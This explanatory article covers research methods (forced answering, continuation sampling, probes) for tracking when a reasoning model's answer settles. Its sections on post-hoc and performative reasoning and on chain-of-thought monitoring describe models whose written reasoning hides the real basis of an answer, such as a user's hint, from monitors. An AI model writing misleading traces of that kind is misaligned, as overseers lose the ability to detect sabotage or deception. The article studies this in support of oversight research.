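# How a language model's answer forms during its reasoning: forced answering, information gain and probes

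## What can be measured when a model is partway through its reasoning?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Given a problem in chemistry or arithmetic, it may write a few sentences or many pages, trying an approach, checking a result and perhaps switching to another approach before stating a conclusion. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. The conclusion usually comes at the end, but the model may have reached it much earlier, which is hard to tell from reading the text. Several methods exist for finding out which answer a model favours at a given point in the trace, though they do not all measure the same thing.

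### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or short groups of digits. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. If the vocabulary had only four tokens, the letters A to D, with logits of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials would be about 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1. A would then have a probability of about 81 per cent, B 11 per cent, and C and D 4 per cent each.

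A sampling step then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, the program appends it to the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Each run is a forward pass. Everything a model writes, trace and answer alike, comes out of this loop, and the probability of a whole trace is therefore a product. For a question Q and trace tokens c₁, c₂, …, c_K, Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, write it as

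p(c₁ … c_K | Q) = p(c₁ | Q) × p(c₂ | Q, c₁) × … × p(c_K | Q, c₁ … c_K₋₁).

The probability of the answer factors in the same way, except that the model now also conditions on the finished trace. Because every draw is random, the same model can produce different traces for the same question and sometimes reach different answers.

Language models are usually transformers, which are stacks of layers. During a forward pass, each layer takes in a list of numbers at every token position and outputs an updated list to the layer above. That list is the activation, or hidden state, at that layer and position. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) indexes it by layer ℓ and token position t. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) uses Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model with 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per list. A 1,000-token trace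 in that model produces about 82 million numbers. The top layer's activation at the last position yields the logits for the next token, and that token is the only part of this process a person can read directly.

Later positions in the text draw on the activations at earlier ones through a mechanism called attention, so a result computed at the fiftieth token may still be available at the five-hundredth without ever having appeared in the text. But information in a transformer moves up through the layers and forward along the text, and it can return to a lower layer only through a written token. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) study this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. One forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, so a long enough calculation in which each step depends on the one before has to pass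 through the trace. They define "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation a model can do with nothing readable in between. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) define "readable" more strictly, as roughly those tokens that the model first learned by imitating human material and that have not since been repurposed to carry another kind of data.

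So on a hard enough problem the trace does some of the work, and on an easy one it need not do any. (Designs that feed hidden states back into lower layers would move that boundary. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a "looped" design of this sort, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed.)

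### Traces, steps and prefixes

In older experiments, a prompt such as "Let's think step by step" gets the model to write a reasoning trace. Reasoning models write one without being asked, and special markers separate it from the reply. To follow an answer as it develops, researchers divide the trace into steps, but they divide it in different ways. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cuts after every sentence. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cuts at blank lines, so each step is a paragraph. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) treats each heading, bullet point and sentence as a separate step. The same step number can therefore mark different points in a trace in different studies. A prefix is the question together with the trace up to the end of some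 step.

Not every reasoning trace can be studied this way. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of governance mechanisms for deployed models, OpenAI returns only summaries of what its reasoning models write, while Anthropic has settings that return the raw trace, a summary or neither. Researchers can't cut a summary at a given step and have the model resume from there, and outsiders can't access the activations of a closed model. Much of the research therefore uses models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS.

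The central question in all these studies is whether the model's answer has already been determined by the end of a given prefix and, if so, what the rest of the text does.

### Three quantities that go by the name of "belief"

Papers often refer to the model's "belief" at some point in the trace. Boppana and colleagues use the word both for the answer a model gives when interrupted and for what a classifier decodes from its activations. The word can easily end up covering a third quantity as well, the answer the model would reach if it were not interrupted.

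To measure the forced-answer distribution, researchers stop the trace after a given step, add an instruction to answer at once, and record the probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, Boppana and colleagues apply the softmax to the logits of the four option letters alone. The result is the probability of each answer given the question, the steps so far and the demand for an answer. Because this demand makes the model output something even if its reasoning has made no progress, *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) separates a forced placeholder from a settled belief.

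The continuation distribution comes from not interrupting. Let the model finish from the same prefix many times over and count where it ends up: if 83 of 100 continuations arrive at B, the estimate for B is 0.83. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues define the exact quantity as a sum over every possible remainder r of the trace:

p(answer a | prefix) = Σ p(r | prefix) × p(a | prefix, r).

Partway through a trace, the probability that the model will reach a given answer is an average over all the ways it could continue its reasoning, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. Forced answering replaces all of these continuations with a single one, the demand to answer now. This should change the probability little near the end of a trace, when there is little left to write, but it can change it a lot near the beginning.

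A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs a probability for each candidate answer. Researchers train it on traces whose endings they know, normally using the answer the model went on to give as the label, whether right or wrong. The probe adds no text and doesn't require the model to answer. It measures whether such a classifier can recover the eventual answer from the activations. Han and colleagues stress that this alone is not evidence that the model has made a decision.

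A long addition pulls the three apart. Take

47,258,631,907,428,536,194 + 52,741,859,360,285,917,638 = 100,000,491,267,714,453,832.

The school method of addition works from right to left, carrying along the way, but a model that writes the sum directly has to work from left to right. Here the first digit is a 1 and not a 9 only because the sixth column from the left adds up to 14, and its carry passes through the five columns to its left, which each add up to nine. Suppose we give this problem to a capable model that would normally work through the columns one at a time, but stop it before it writes anything.

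The forced answer is probably wrong, because the model has to produce 21 digits in order with nowhere to note a carry. The numbers need to be long because models often get short sums right without any working. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports that when frontier models of 2025 were asked for just the answer, their accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. The continuation distribution puts nearly all its weight on the correct sum, because nearly every run of careful column addition ends there. A probe for the final sum may find nothing, since the network may not have computed it. A probe might still recover intermediate results, such as whether a particular column receives a carry, which Dalton trains probes to predict.

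So at one and the same moment the readings are "wrong", "right" and "blank", and no instrument has malfunctioned. Ten columns later the trace contains the last ten digits of the sum. The forced answer now has less left to get wrong, the continuation distribution has hardly moved, and a probe may well pick up the digits already on the page. After the final column all three should agree. (For the capital of France they would probably have agreed from the start.)

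The example also shows that "determined" can mean either that the model's final answer is predictable or that the model has already worked it out. Before the first column, the answer is determined only in the first sense, so the model still needs the remaining steps. The continuation distribution can therefore stay at 99 per cent from beginning to end even if the model computes the answer entirely in the trace.

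### Post-hoc and performative reasoning

Post-hoc reasoning is reasoning written after the answer has already been determined. Lanham and colleagues describe it as "produced after a certain conclusion has already been guaranteed", and they propose testing for it by cutting the trace short and checking whether the model still gives the same answer. Based on that test, an answer counts as determined here once the model no longer needs the remaining steps to give it. A looser reading of "guaranteed" would make the whole of the long addition post-hoc, which can't be the intended meaning. Cox and colleagues use the term only when the answer precedes the entire trace, and they call such an answer pre-committed.

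Lanham and colleagues point out that a trace coming before the answer does not show that the trace produced the answer. They also warn that a post-hoc trace can still be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model got its answer, and that a trace that is not post-hoc can be unfaithful in other ways.

Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation while the model already strongly favours an answer it has not stated. Boppana and colleagues, who take the term from *Performative Thinking?* (2025), describe it as a mismatch between external and internal deliberation. It overlaps with post-hoc reasoning, but a trace that opens with "The answer is B" and then lists reasons may be post-hoc without being performative, because the answer is already stated. The reasoning may be performative if the trace weighs B against C for three paragraphs while every forced answer along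 the way is B at 99 per cent.

Detecting performative reasoning requires measuring both the model's internal preference and what the text has disclosed. Boppana and colleagues measure disclosure with a text monitor, a second language model that receives only the written trace and reports which answer, if any, the trace has reached. The continuation distribution is not a suitable measure of the preference, because it would label an addition "performative" even when the model actually has to carry it out. The term also does not imply that the model intends to put on a show. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) objects even to treating the length of a trace as a sign of "thinking effort", and the definition of performative reasoning does not require any such assumption.

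### Who needs the difference

AI developers run monitors over their models' reasoning traces to catch sabotage or deception before it does damage, and OpenAI calls preserving this ability a core goal of its research programme. Davies and Bearman break the ability down into a chain of conditions. The trace has to exist, be necessary for complex reasoning, be in readable language, and reflect the computation the model performed. The monitor then has to detect the harm, and do so better than it would from the model's actions alone.

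Post-hoc reasoning puts the third of these conditions at risk. Suppose a prompt hints that the user would like option B, and the model settles on B for that reason but then writes a page of plausible chemistry to support it. A monitor that reads the page learns nothing about the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a visible trace is not necessarily faithful, and describes a path from internal computation through the written trace to the monitor's verdict. Comparing a probe's output or a forced answer with the text at the same step partly checks the first part of that path, from computation to trace. It can show that the model had B available before it began writing the chemistry, but not that the hint was the reason.

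The other group wants to save computation. Every token of a trace requires a forward pass, and providers charge for it. If the answer stops changing a third of the way through, a system could take the answer there and skip the rest, which is called early exit. The forced answer is the relevant measurement for this purpose, because it is what the user will receive. In the long addition, a system that stopped as soon as the continuation distribution was concentrated almost entirely on one answer would stop before the first column and would probably return the wrong sum.

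## How is an answer forced from an unfinished trace?

Forced answering requires a finished trace and a way to restart the model from the middle of it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal description of the procedure.

1. Give the model the question, let it reason and answer as usual, and save the whole trace.
2. Split the trace into n steps.
3. Build n + 1 prefixes. The shortest contains the question and no reasoning, the next adds step 1, and so on up to the full trace.
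4. Append to each prefix the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, then a suffix that calls for the answer at once. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, their suffix is "Therefore, the final answer is" plus an opening box for the model to fill.
5. Run the model on each of the n + 1 texts. Either read off the probability of every option at the next token, or let the model write a short answer.

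The result is a list of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, which *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls the answer trajectory.

Researchers save the trace because if the model reasoned afresh for each cut, a change between A₃ and A₄ might come from the new text instead of step 4. A saved trace also allows a fair comparison of methods. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ten early-exit methods by replaying the same stored traces to each.

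Here is an invented example. A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 per cent and later takes 20 per cent off the new price. Is the final price (A) the same as the original, (B) 4 per cent lower, (C) 4 per cent higher or (D) 20 per cent lower? A small model writes five sentences and answers B. Forcing an answer before the first sentence and after each one gives these probabilities:

| Step | Sentence added | A | B | C | D | Forced answer |
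|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (none) | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.06 | A |
| 1 | The two percentages apply to different amounts. | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.05 | B |
| 2 | The price goes up by 20 per cent and then down by 20 per cent. | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.05 | A |
| 3 | From £100 it rises to £120, and 20 per cent of £120 is £24. | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.02 | B |
| 4 | £120 minus £24 is £96. | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | B |
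| 5 | That is 4 per cent lower, so the answer is B. | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | B |

The trajectory is A, B, A, B, B, B. It starts at A, the common mistake of thinking the two changes cancel out. It returns to A when the second sentence restates the problem, and stays at B once the trace contains the £24.

### Choices that change the result

If the first two sentences had formed a single paragraph and the researchers had cut at paragraphs, the trajectory would have been A, A, B, B, B, without the brief switch to B. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, use a division between paragraphs and sentences. They split at paragraphs, cut again before any sentence that starts with a word such as "Wait" or "Therefore", and merge pieces of fewer than 12 words into the piece before. Scalena and colleagues point out that even sentences can be too coarse, since the answer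 may change partway through one.

The suffix has to make the model answer immediately. For DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues close the thinking and open a data field named "answer", so that the next token should be a letter. They chose the prompts that most often produced one of the four letters straight away. Datta and colleagues do the same for multiple-choice questions, but they open a box for numbers and begin a tool call for tool-choice tasks. The wording of the suffix can influence the answer.

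Reading probabilities off the option letters also means rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose the letters A to D together get only 2 per cent of the probability after some prefix, because nearly all the rest goes to words that would continue the reasoning. If B has 1.6 of those 2 points, the forced-answer distribution puts B at 80 per cent. That makes B look like a settled answer, even though the model had only a 2 per cent chance of giving any of the letters next. The combined probability of the letters is therefore worth recording too.

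With greedy decoding, the model always takes the most probable token, so after the first sentence about the coat it would answer B every time, whereas sampling would give A in 38 per cent of runs. Greedy decoding makes the trajectory reproducible, but it hides whether B has a probability of 0.47 or 0.90. Sampling a single answer per prefix adds random changes to the trajectory. Nguyen and colleagues deal with this in one experiment by sampling eight answers at every cut and estimating how often the model answers correctly.

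In some trajectories, the answer changes often even without sampling noise. Datta and colleagues record the most probable option at each step on multiple-choice questions, and Qwen3-4B's answer still changes 3.6 times per trace on average. Datta and colleagues also compute a smoothed trajectory, because many of these changes reverse within a step or two. It accepts a new answer only after that answer has held for k steps in a row, which lowers the average to 0.6 changes. With k = 2, the coat trajectory becomes A, A, A, A, B, B, which has one change instead of three, but that change comes a step later.

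Longer answers are harder to handle. Datta and colleagues keep only those numerical questions whose correct answer is a single token. Scalena and colleagues let the model write up to 64 tokens. Nguyen and colleagues allow 20 tokens for most tasks but 2,048 for programming. Programs in their tests run to about 600 tokens, and the first 20 tend to be the same imports and function declarations regardless of the method that follows.

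When answers are longer than a single letter, researchers need a rule for deciding whether two of them are the same. Comparing only the text would count 3/2 and 1.5 as different and record a change of answer that never happened. Scalena and colleagues strip out formatting, then use a symbolic mathematics library to check whether two expressions are equal. For web searches, Datta and colleagues turn each query into a vector and treat two queries as equal if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9. A lower threshold would count more queries as equal, so the same data would produce steadier trajectories.

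Scalena and colleagues measure confidence by the probability of the answer's first token alone, which causes a further problem when different answers begin with the same token. In one of their traces, from a competition problem given to Qwen3-14B, the final answer is 49 and its first token is 4. At earlier cuts the model produces 420 and 406, which also start with 4, so a high probability for 4 doesn't show that the model would answer 49. They discard every trace in which a different answer shares the final answer's first token at any prefix, about 9 per cent of traces on average. The rate is close to zero on multiple-choice questions but reaches 57 per cent for Gemma 4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition.

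They also drop traces where the model answers correctly without reasoning, or where the full trace raises the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. This leaves only problems on which reasoning helped a lot. Datta and colleagues apply no such filter, and in 59 per cent of their multiple-choice traces from Qwen3-4B the forced answer never changes. Averages from the two studies therefore describe different populations of traces.

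Studies also differ in what they compare the forced answer with. Most use the model's own final answer, right or wrong. Zhai and colleagues use the correct answer, keep only traces that end correctly, and look for the earliest step after which the forced answer is correct. They count everything after that step as redundant. In the coat trace this happens after sentence 1, so 80 per cent of the trace is redundant, even though the forced answer is wrong again one sentence later. Datta and colleagues count from the last change in the forced answer, which makes only the final two sentences redundant, or 40 per cent of the trace.

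Zhai and colleagues also gave the same prefixes to GPT-4o-mini to see how much of the trace a different model would need. Redundancy fell from 69 to 58 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics, and from 91 to 31 per cent for a Qwen3 reasoning model. They suggest that Qwen3 is good at extracting answers from text in its own style. But Qwen3 may also be able to solve many of these problems from the question alone, which GPT-4o-mini can't. Testing the models with none of the trace would help to separate the two explanations, but their measure starts at step 1.

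### What it costs

A model needs one forward pass for each token it writes, but it can read existing text in a single pass because all the tokens are already available. Forcing a one-token answer at every cut therefore takes n + 1 passes, and forcing an m-token answer at every cut takes about m times as many.

Without a shortcut, each pass starts again from the question. A trace of 100 steps with 50 tokens each has 5,000 tokens, but its prefixes contain 50 × (0 + 1 + … + 100) = 252,500 tokens of reasoning in total.

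Caching removes most of this computation. Activations at one position never depend on later text, so the program can store each position's keys and values (the two lists of numbers that attention uses) and reuse them at every later cut. At each cut, the model then processes only the marker, the suffix and the answer. At 15 tokens per cut, the 101 cuts require 101 × 15 = 1,515 tokens.

According to *RKSC* (2026), a paper on faster multi-step inference, the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang reuse stored results only where the new text begins with exactly the same tokens, so the request for an answer must come after the prefix. One early-exit method that Nguyen and colleagues tested asked for a confidence score in a newly formatted conversation, which made the stored results unusable, so Nguyen and colleagues moved the request to the end of the reasoning. They measure overhead by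 counting generated tokens and assume that storing and loading the cache adds no overhead, which isn't true in practice.

Caching reduces computation enough to make the method practical for research. Scalena and colleagues still consider it too computationally intensive for live traffic, which is one of their reasons for training probes.

### The original experiments

Lanham and colleagues proposed the test in 2023 and called it "early answering". Their model had 175 billion parameters and was trained as a helpful assistant, but not specially trained to reason at length. They sampled 100 step-by-step traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. They then added a user message asking for the single most likely answer and started the reply with an opening bracket, so that the next token would be a letter. The traces averaged four sentences, and 89 per cent had between three and six.

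Researchers cut each trace after every sentence and checked whether the answer forced at that point matched the one from the full trace. They plotted the share of matches against the share of the trace kept, which gives a curve that ends at 100 per cent. If the model never needed the trace, the curve stays at 100 per cent throughout. The more the answer depends on late sentences, the larger the area over the curve.

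For a single trace, let mᵢ be 1 if Aᵢ equals the final answer and 0 otherwise. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, compute the area with the trapezoidal rule, which averages the two ends of each strip:

area over the curve = 1 − (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ₋₁ + mᵢ)/2, with i running from 1 to n.

The coat trace has matches 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Its five strips have heights of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5. Dividing by 5 gives an area of 0.7 under the curve and 0.3 over it. The area over the curve is 0 if the forced answer never changes. Its maximum for a trace of n sentences is 1 − 1/(2n), or 0.875 for four sentences, because the full trace always matches itself. Lanham and colleagues calculated an area for each trace length and weighted it by the share of traces of that length.

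| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic, civil service exams) | 0.26 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions, 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 82 | 84 |
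| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 96 | 96 |

The trace changed the answer least often on three science tasks, less than 10 per cent of the time. On AQuA, it changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and forced answers seldom matched the final answer until the last two sentences of the trace.

LogiQA has the second-highest score, but reasoning raises accuracy on it by only one point, so the traces changed many answers without making them better overall. The scores line up much more closely with accuracy before any reasoning than with the gain from reasoning: the worse the model does without a trace, the higher the score. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its trace where it can't do the task otherwise. Guessing may explain part of this pattern. AQuA questions have five options, so 28 per cent accuracy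 without a trace isn't far above chance, and a guess made at sentence 0 will usually differ from an answer worked out by sentence 4.

Cutting a trace removes computation as well as words, because the model no longer processes the missing tokens. To separate the two, Lanham and colleagues replaced whole traces with rows of dots of up to the same length, and accuracy was no better than with no trace. For this model, then, the benefit of a trace came from its words rather than from the extra tokens alone. They also inserted a mistake into one sentence of the trace and let the model continue from there. The tasks ranked in almost the same order as when traces were cut, with only MMLU and HellaSwag changing places.

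To study model size, they used only the first point of the curve, the forced answer with no reasoning, since it predicted the full score well. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion one. On six of them, it did so more often than any other size tested, including smaller models, which gained little from reasoning. They repeated the comparison on addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and models of any given size did so more often on easier sums. So how post-hoc a trace is depends on both the model and the task.

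Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether breaking questions into smaller ones would make a model from the same family as Claude 1.3 depend more on what it writes. For example, to find out whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asks what year each band formed. In "chain-of-thought decomposition", the model writes all the subquestions and their answers in a single response. In "factored decomposition", it answers each subquestion in a separate conversation, without seeing the original question, and then combines the results.

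The experiment used 300 questions from each of four tasks and averaged the area, scaled from 0 to 100, over traces of all lengths. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning scored 10.8, chain-of-thought decomposition 11.7 and factored decomposition 20.5. The question-and-answer format therefore made little difference by this measure, while separating the conversations nearly doubled the score. But accuracy fell from 86.0 to 81.8 per cent. Some of the additional changes of answer may have come from poor answers to subquestions, which led the model to abandon a correct answer it would have given outright.

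### From four sentences to thousands of tokens

Prompted traces usually run to a few hundred tokens, while models trained to reason often write more than 5,000, according to *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025). On competition mathematics, Zhai and colleagues found averages of 21 to 62 steps per correct trace, depending on the model. A curve that once had five points can now have dozens or hundreds, which shows much more precisely when the answer changes. Longer traces also leave much more text after the answer has settled. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that the answer settles before the end in 88 and 83 per cent of traces on two problem sets.

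The way of interrupting the model has also changed. Lanham and colleagues could add another user message, which is normal in a conversation. Reasoning models learn to write an end-of-thinking marker when they finish, but forced answering inserts it in the middle of an argument, where they would rarely put it. Boppana and colleagues suspect that this unfamiliar text causes trouble for smaller models. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 and 32 billion parameters, forced answers matched the final answer less often in the second half of the trace than in the first, although a probe on the same activations became more accurate.

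The inserted end-of-thinking marker sometimes fails to stop the reasoning. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) documents models that keep reasoning and correcting themselves in the space for the answer, then write an end-of-thinking marker of their own. Making the model attend more strongly to the inserted marker reduced this behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues check for it by searching the final answers for stray markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". If the model can write several hundred tokens, it may work out an answer it didn't have at the cut. Reading only the next token's probabilities avoids this problem because it leaves no room for extra reasoning.

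## Does a forced answer report a settled belief?

Forced answering always returns an answer, so if the model answers 12 after step 3, it may have worked out 12, or 12 may only be a plausible continuation of the suffix. The objection is that the early part of an answer trajectory may reflect the demand for an answer more than the reasoning.

### Asking the same prefix twice

If the model has already settled on an answer, the wording of the demand for it shouldn't matter much. Mo, Zhao and Geng tested this in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* by interrupting the same saved traces at the same places with two different suffixes, their own and one from an early-exit method called CertaIndex. The traces came from two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, working on competition mathematics. The two suffixes produced different answers 54 per cent of the time in the first tenth of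 a trace and 16 per cent of the time in the final third.

Across all 46,360 pairs, the two suffixes' rates of correct answers differed by only 0.9 percentage points, which is evidence against one suffix having worked worse than the other. Mo and colleagues also point out that a model with a settled but mistaken answer should have given the same wrong value both times. They conclude that an early interruption forces an answer before the reasoning has converged.

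That seems right for many of the early cases, though it doesn't make the answers arbitrary. If the model gives 12 a probability of 0.30 and 15 a probability of 0.28, a small change of wording can reverse their order. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the procedure too, since the suffixes still produce different answers 13 per cent of the time at the end of the trace. The 54 per cent figure doesn't carry over to multiple-choice tasks, because random guesses on a four-option question would agree a quarter of the time, while open-ended mathematics allows many more possible answers.

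### Answers that are stable but not settled

A forced answer can stay the same for much of a trace and still be wrong, so stability alone is not enough reason to trust it. In one trace from the same study, Mo and colleagues forced an answer every 64 tokens on a problem that asks for a cosine. The model answered 0 at the first 27 cuts, almost halfway through the trace, and later reached the correct answer, −24/25. Another problem asks what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. It offers no answer options, but the forced answer was the letter D for more than two thirds of that trace.

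To find out how common such cases are, two annotators independently labelled all 134 instances where successive forced answers agreed on a wrong value in one exploratory run.

| Label | Cases | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not converged: an intermediate quantity, a placeholder or a guess | 76 | 56.7 |
| Format artefact, such as a letter for an open question | 25 | 18.7 |
| Settled on a wrong number, expression or sign | 33 | 24.6 |

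So only about a quarter of these stable wrong answers were mistakes the model had settled on. The run used one 7-billion-parameter model on one benchmark, with traces of at most 3,072 tokens. Mo and colleagues note that it required only a short stretch of agreement, and that unconverged answers are most common under that condition. The sample also contains no correct answers, so we can't use it to estimate what share of all stable answers are unsettled.

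Repeated agreement is weak evidence because neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their text. In self-consistency, a method that samples several separate traces and takes a majority vote, a mistake in one trace need not appear in the others. Forcing an answer after step 20 and again after step 21 gives two readings of a single line of reasoning, and a mistake in step 5 affects both. (What it costs to stop at a stable answer is a matter for a later section.)

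### Why one measurement drifts and the other does not

The alternative is to let the model finish. Write qₜ(a) for the probability of answer *a* in the continuation distribution after step t. The model will next write some step s, and by the law of total probability

qₜ(a) = Σ p(s | prefix) × qₜ₊₁(a | prefix, s), summing over every possible next step s.

The right-hand side is the average of the next value, weighted by how likely the model is to write each possible next step, so the current value equals the expected next value. The probability can rise or fall a great deal on a particular trace, but its expected change at each step is zero. A sequence with this property is a martingale. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, prove that the probability that the final answer will be correct has this property.

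Suppose that in the coat problem, 90 per cent of continuations from the bare question end at B. In 80 per cent of runs the model opens with a useful sentence, after which 95 per cent of continuations end at B. In the other 20 per cent it opens with a misleading sentence, after which only 70 per cent do. The average after one sentence is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

That rule doesn't apply to the forced-answer distribution. Its value after step t is the probability of *a* if the model must answer then, and its value after step t + 1 is the probability if the model must answer one step later. These are different events, so the first probability need not equal the average of the second over possible next sentences. In the coat trace, the forced probability of B was 0.24 before any reasoning and 0.47 after a useful sentence. If it were 0.30 after a misleading one, it would rise whichever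 of the two sentences the model wrote.

If a model uses its trace to work out the answer, we should expect forced answers to become more accurate as the trace grows, because the model no longer has to produce unaided the results it has already written down. Zhou and colleagues forced answers every 512 tokens from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on competition problems. Between 512 and 1,024 tokens, the accuracy of the forced answers on the same traces rose by 21.5 percentage points. It had risen another 11 points by 1,536 tokens.

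At the end of the trace the two measurements coincide, since there is nothing left to write. The continuation distribution isn't expected to move, so the forced answer has to close whatever gap remains:

continuation probability now − forced probability now = expected rise in the forced probability over the rest of the trace.

In the long addition, the gap is close to 1 at the start, and the model has to write out the columns to close it. If the gap is negative, further reasoning is expected to make the answer worse.

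The no-drift result holds only if the model writes the trace and the continuations with the same sampling settings and researchers don't select traces by how they ended. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) proves that among traces with a correct final answer, the probability of that answer rises on average. In the coat example, if we keep only the traces that end at B, the share with a useful opening rises from 80 to 84.4 per cent, and the average probability of B after one sentence is 0.911 instead of 0.90. Plotting each trace's probability for whichever answer it eventually gave has a similar effect. Such a curve may therefore rise only because the traces or answers were chosen after the endings were known.

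The absence of drift is also not a sign of good reasoning, since it holds even for a model that picks its answers at random. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) does use the martingale property as a standard of rational belief, but applies it to the belief a piece of reasoning expresses. A second model scored how strongly the text expressed that belief at its beginning and at its end, on tasks such as forecasting events. The change was often predictable from the starting belief, with the text expressing more confidence in whatever it had favoured. This doesn't conflict with the derivation, which is about how often continuations end in each answer.

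### Where the two come apart

Zhou and colleagues used a false hint to separate the model's forced answer from the answer it reaches when it continues reasoning. They took 90 prefixes from which the model gave the correct forced answer, and added a false statement that there had been an error and that the correct answer was a different value. When they forced an answer immediately after the hint, only 32.2 per cent of the answers were correct, and 64.4 per cent repeated the false value. When they let the model continue, its final answer was correct 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the hint.

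When the added text expressed doubt but named no alternative, 91.7 per cent of forced answers stayed correct. The model seems to have mostly copied the latest candidate answer in the text when it had to answer immediately. When it had room to reason, it checked that candidate and rejected it.

Forced answering can also fail to detect a step whose effect comes later. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model working out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first counts four for each of the five digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, which leads to the correct answer, 19, around sentence 41. The share of continuations ending at 19 jumps at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this change, because the model has only begun the calculation and can't yet use its result.

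Bogdan and colleagues explain that if the model needs a certain sentence and always writes it late, forced answers before that sentence will be poor, however much the earlier sentences contributed. Across 20 traces, calculations shifted forced answers the most. When they instead replaced a sentence and let the model finish 100 times, planning and backtracking sentences mattered more. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that models often write a removed idea again later, so this second method can make a step the answer depends on look unimportant.

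A forced answer therefore measures what the trace so far is sufficient for, which may be quite different from what the model will conclude.

Even the final answer of the original trace is only one sample of what the model might conclude. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut traces at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and had the model finish its reasoning from each cut. They tested seven open models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The answers from different cuts often agreed from early on when the model had originally solved the problem, but tended to keep changing when it had failed. Replacing the original answer with the most frequent one raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on the 2024 problems and 10 per cent on the 2025 ones. Some traces went wrong only near the end, and the model reached the right answer from most of the earlier cuts. In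 such cases, a forced answer that disagrees with the trace's final answer may better reflect what the model usually concludes.

The experiment ran one continuation per cut, which gives a single answer at each point rather than a distribution. Each continuation also had a fresh allowance of 8,192 tokens, so some of the gain may come from having more tokens to finish. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) restarts each trace from a fixed fraction of its length and reports a related pattern, in which the original answer comes back more often when it was correct.

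### A test of sufficiency

For some purposes, researchers want to know whether part of a reasoning trace is enough to produce the answer. If a model answers −24/25 when stopped halfway, and does so under several wordings, then it didn't need the rest of the trace to give that answer. This is the condition in the definition of post-hoc reasoning. It holds whether or not the model was about to answer, and researchers can test it without claiming that the model held a belief.

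A correct forced answer is more informative than a wrong one, at least when the answer is hard to guess. A model is unlikely to produce −24/25 by luck, but a match on a four-option question might well be luck. A wrong forced answer could mean that the prefix lacks something the model needs, or only that the suffix led the model to output an arbitrary letter.

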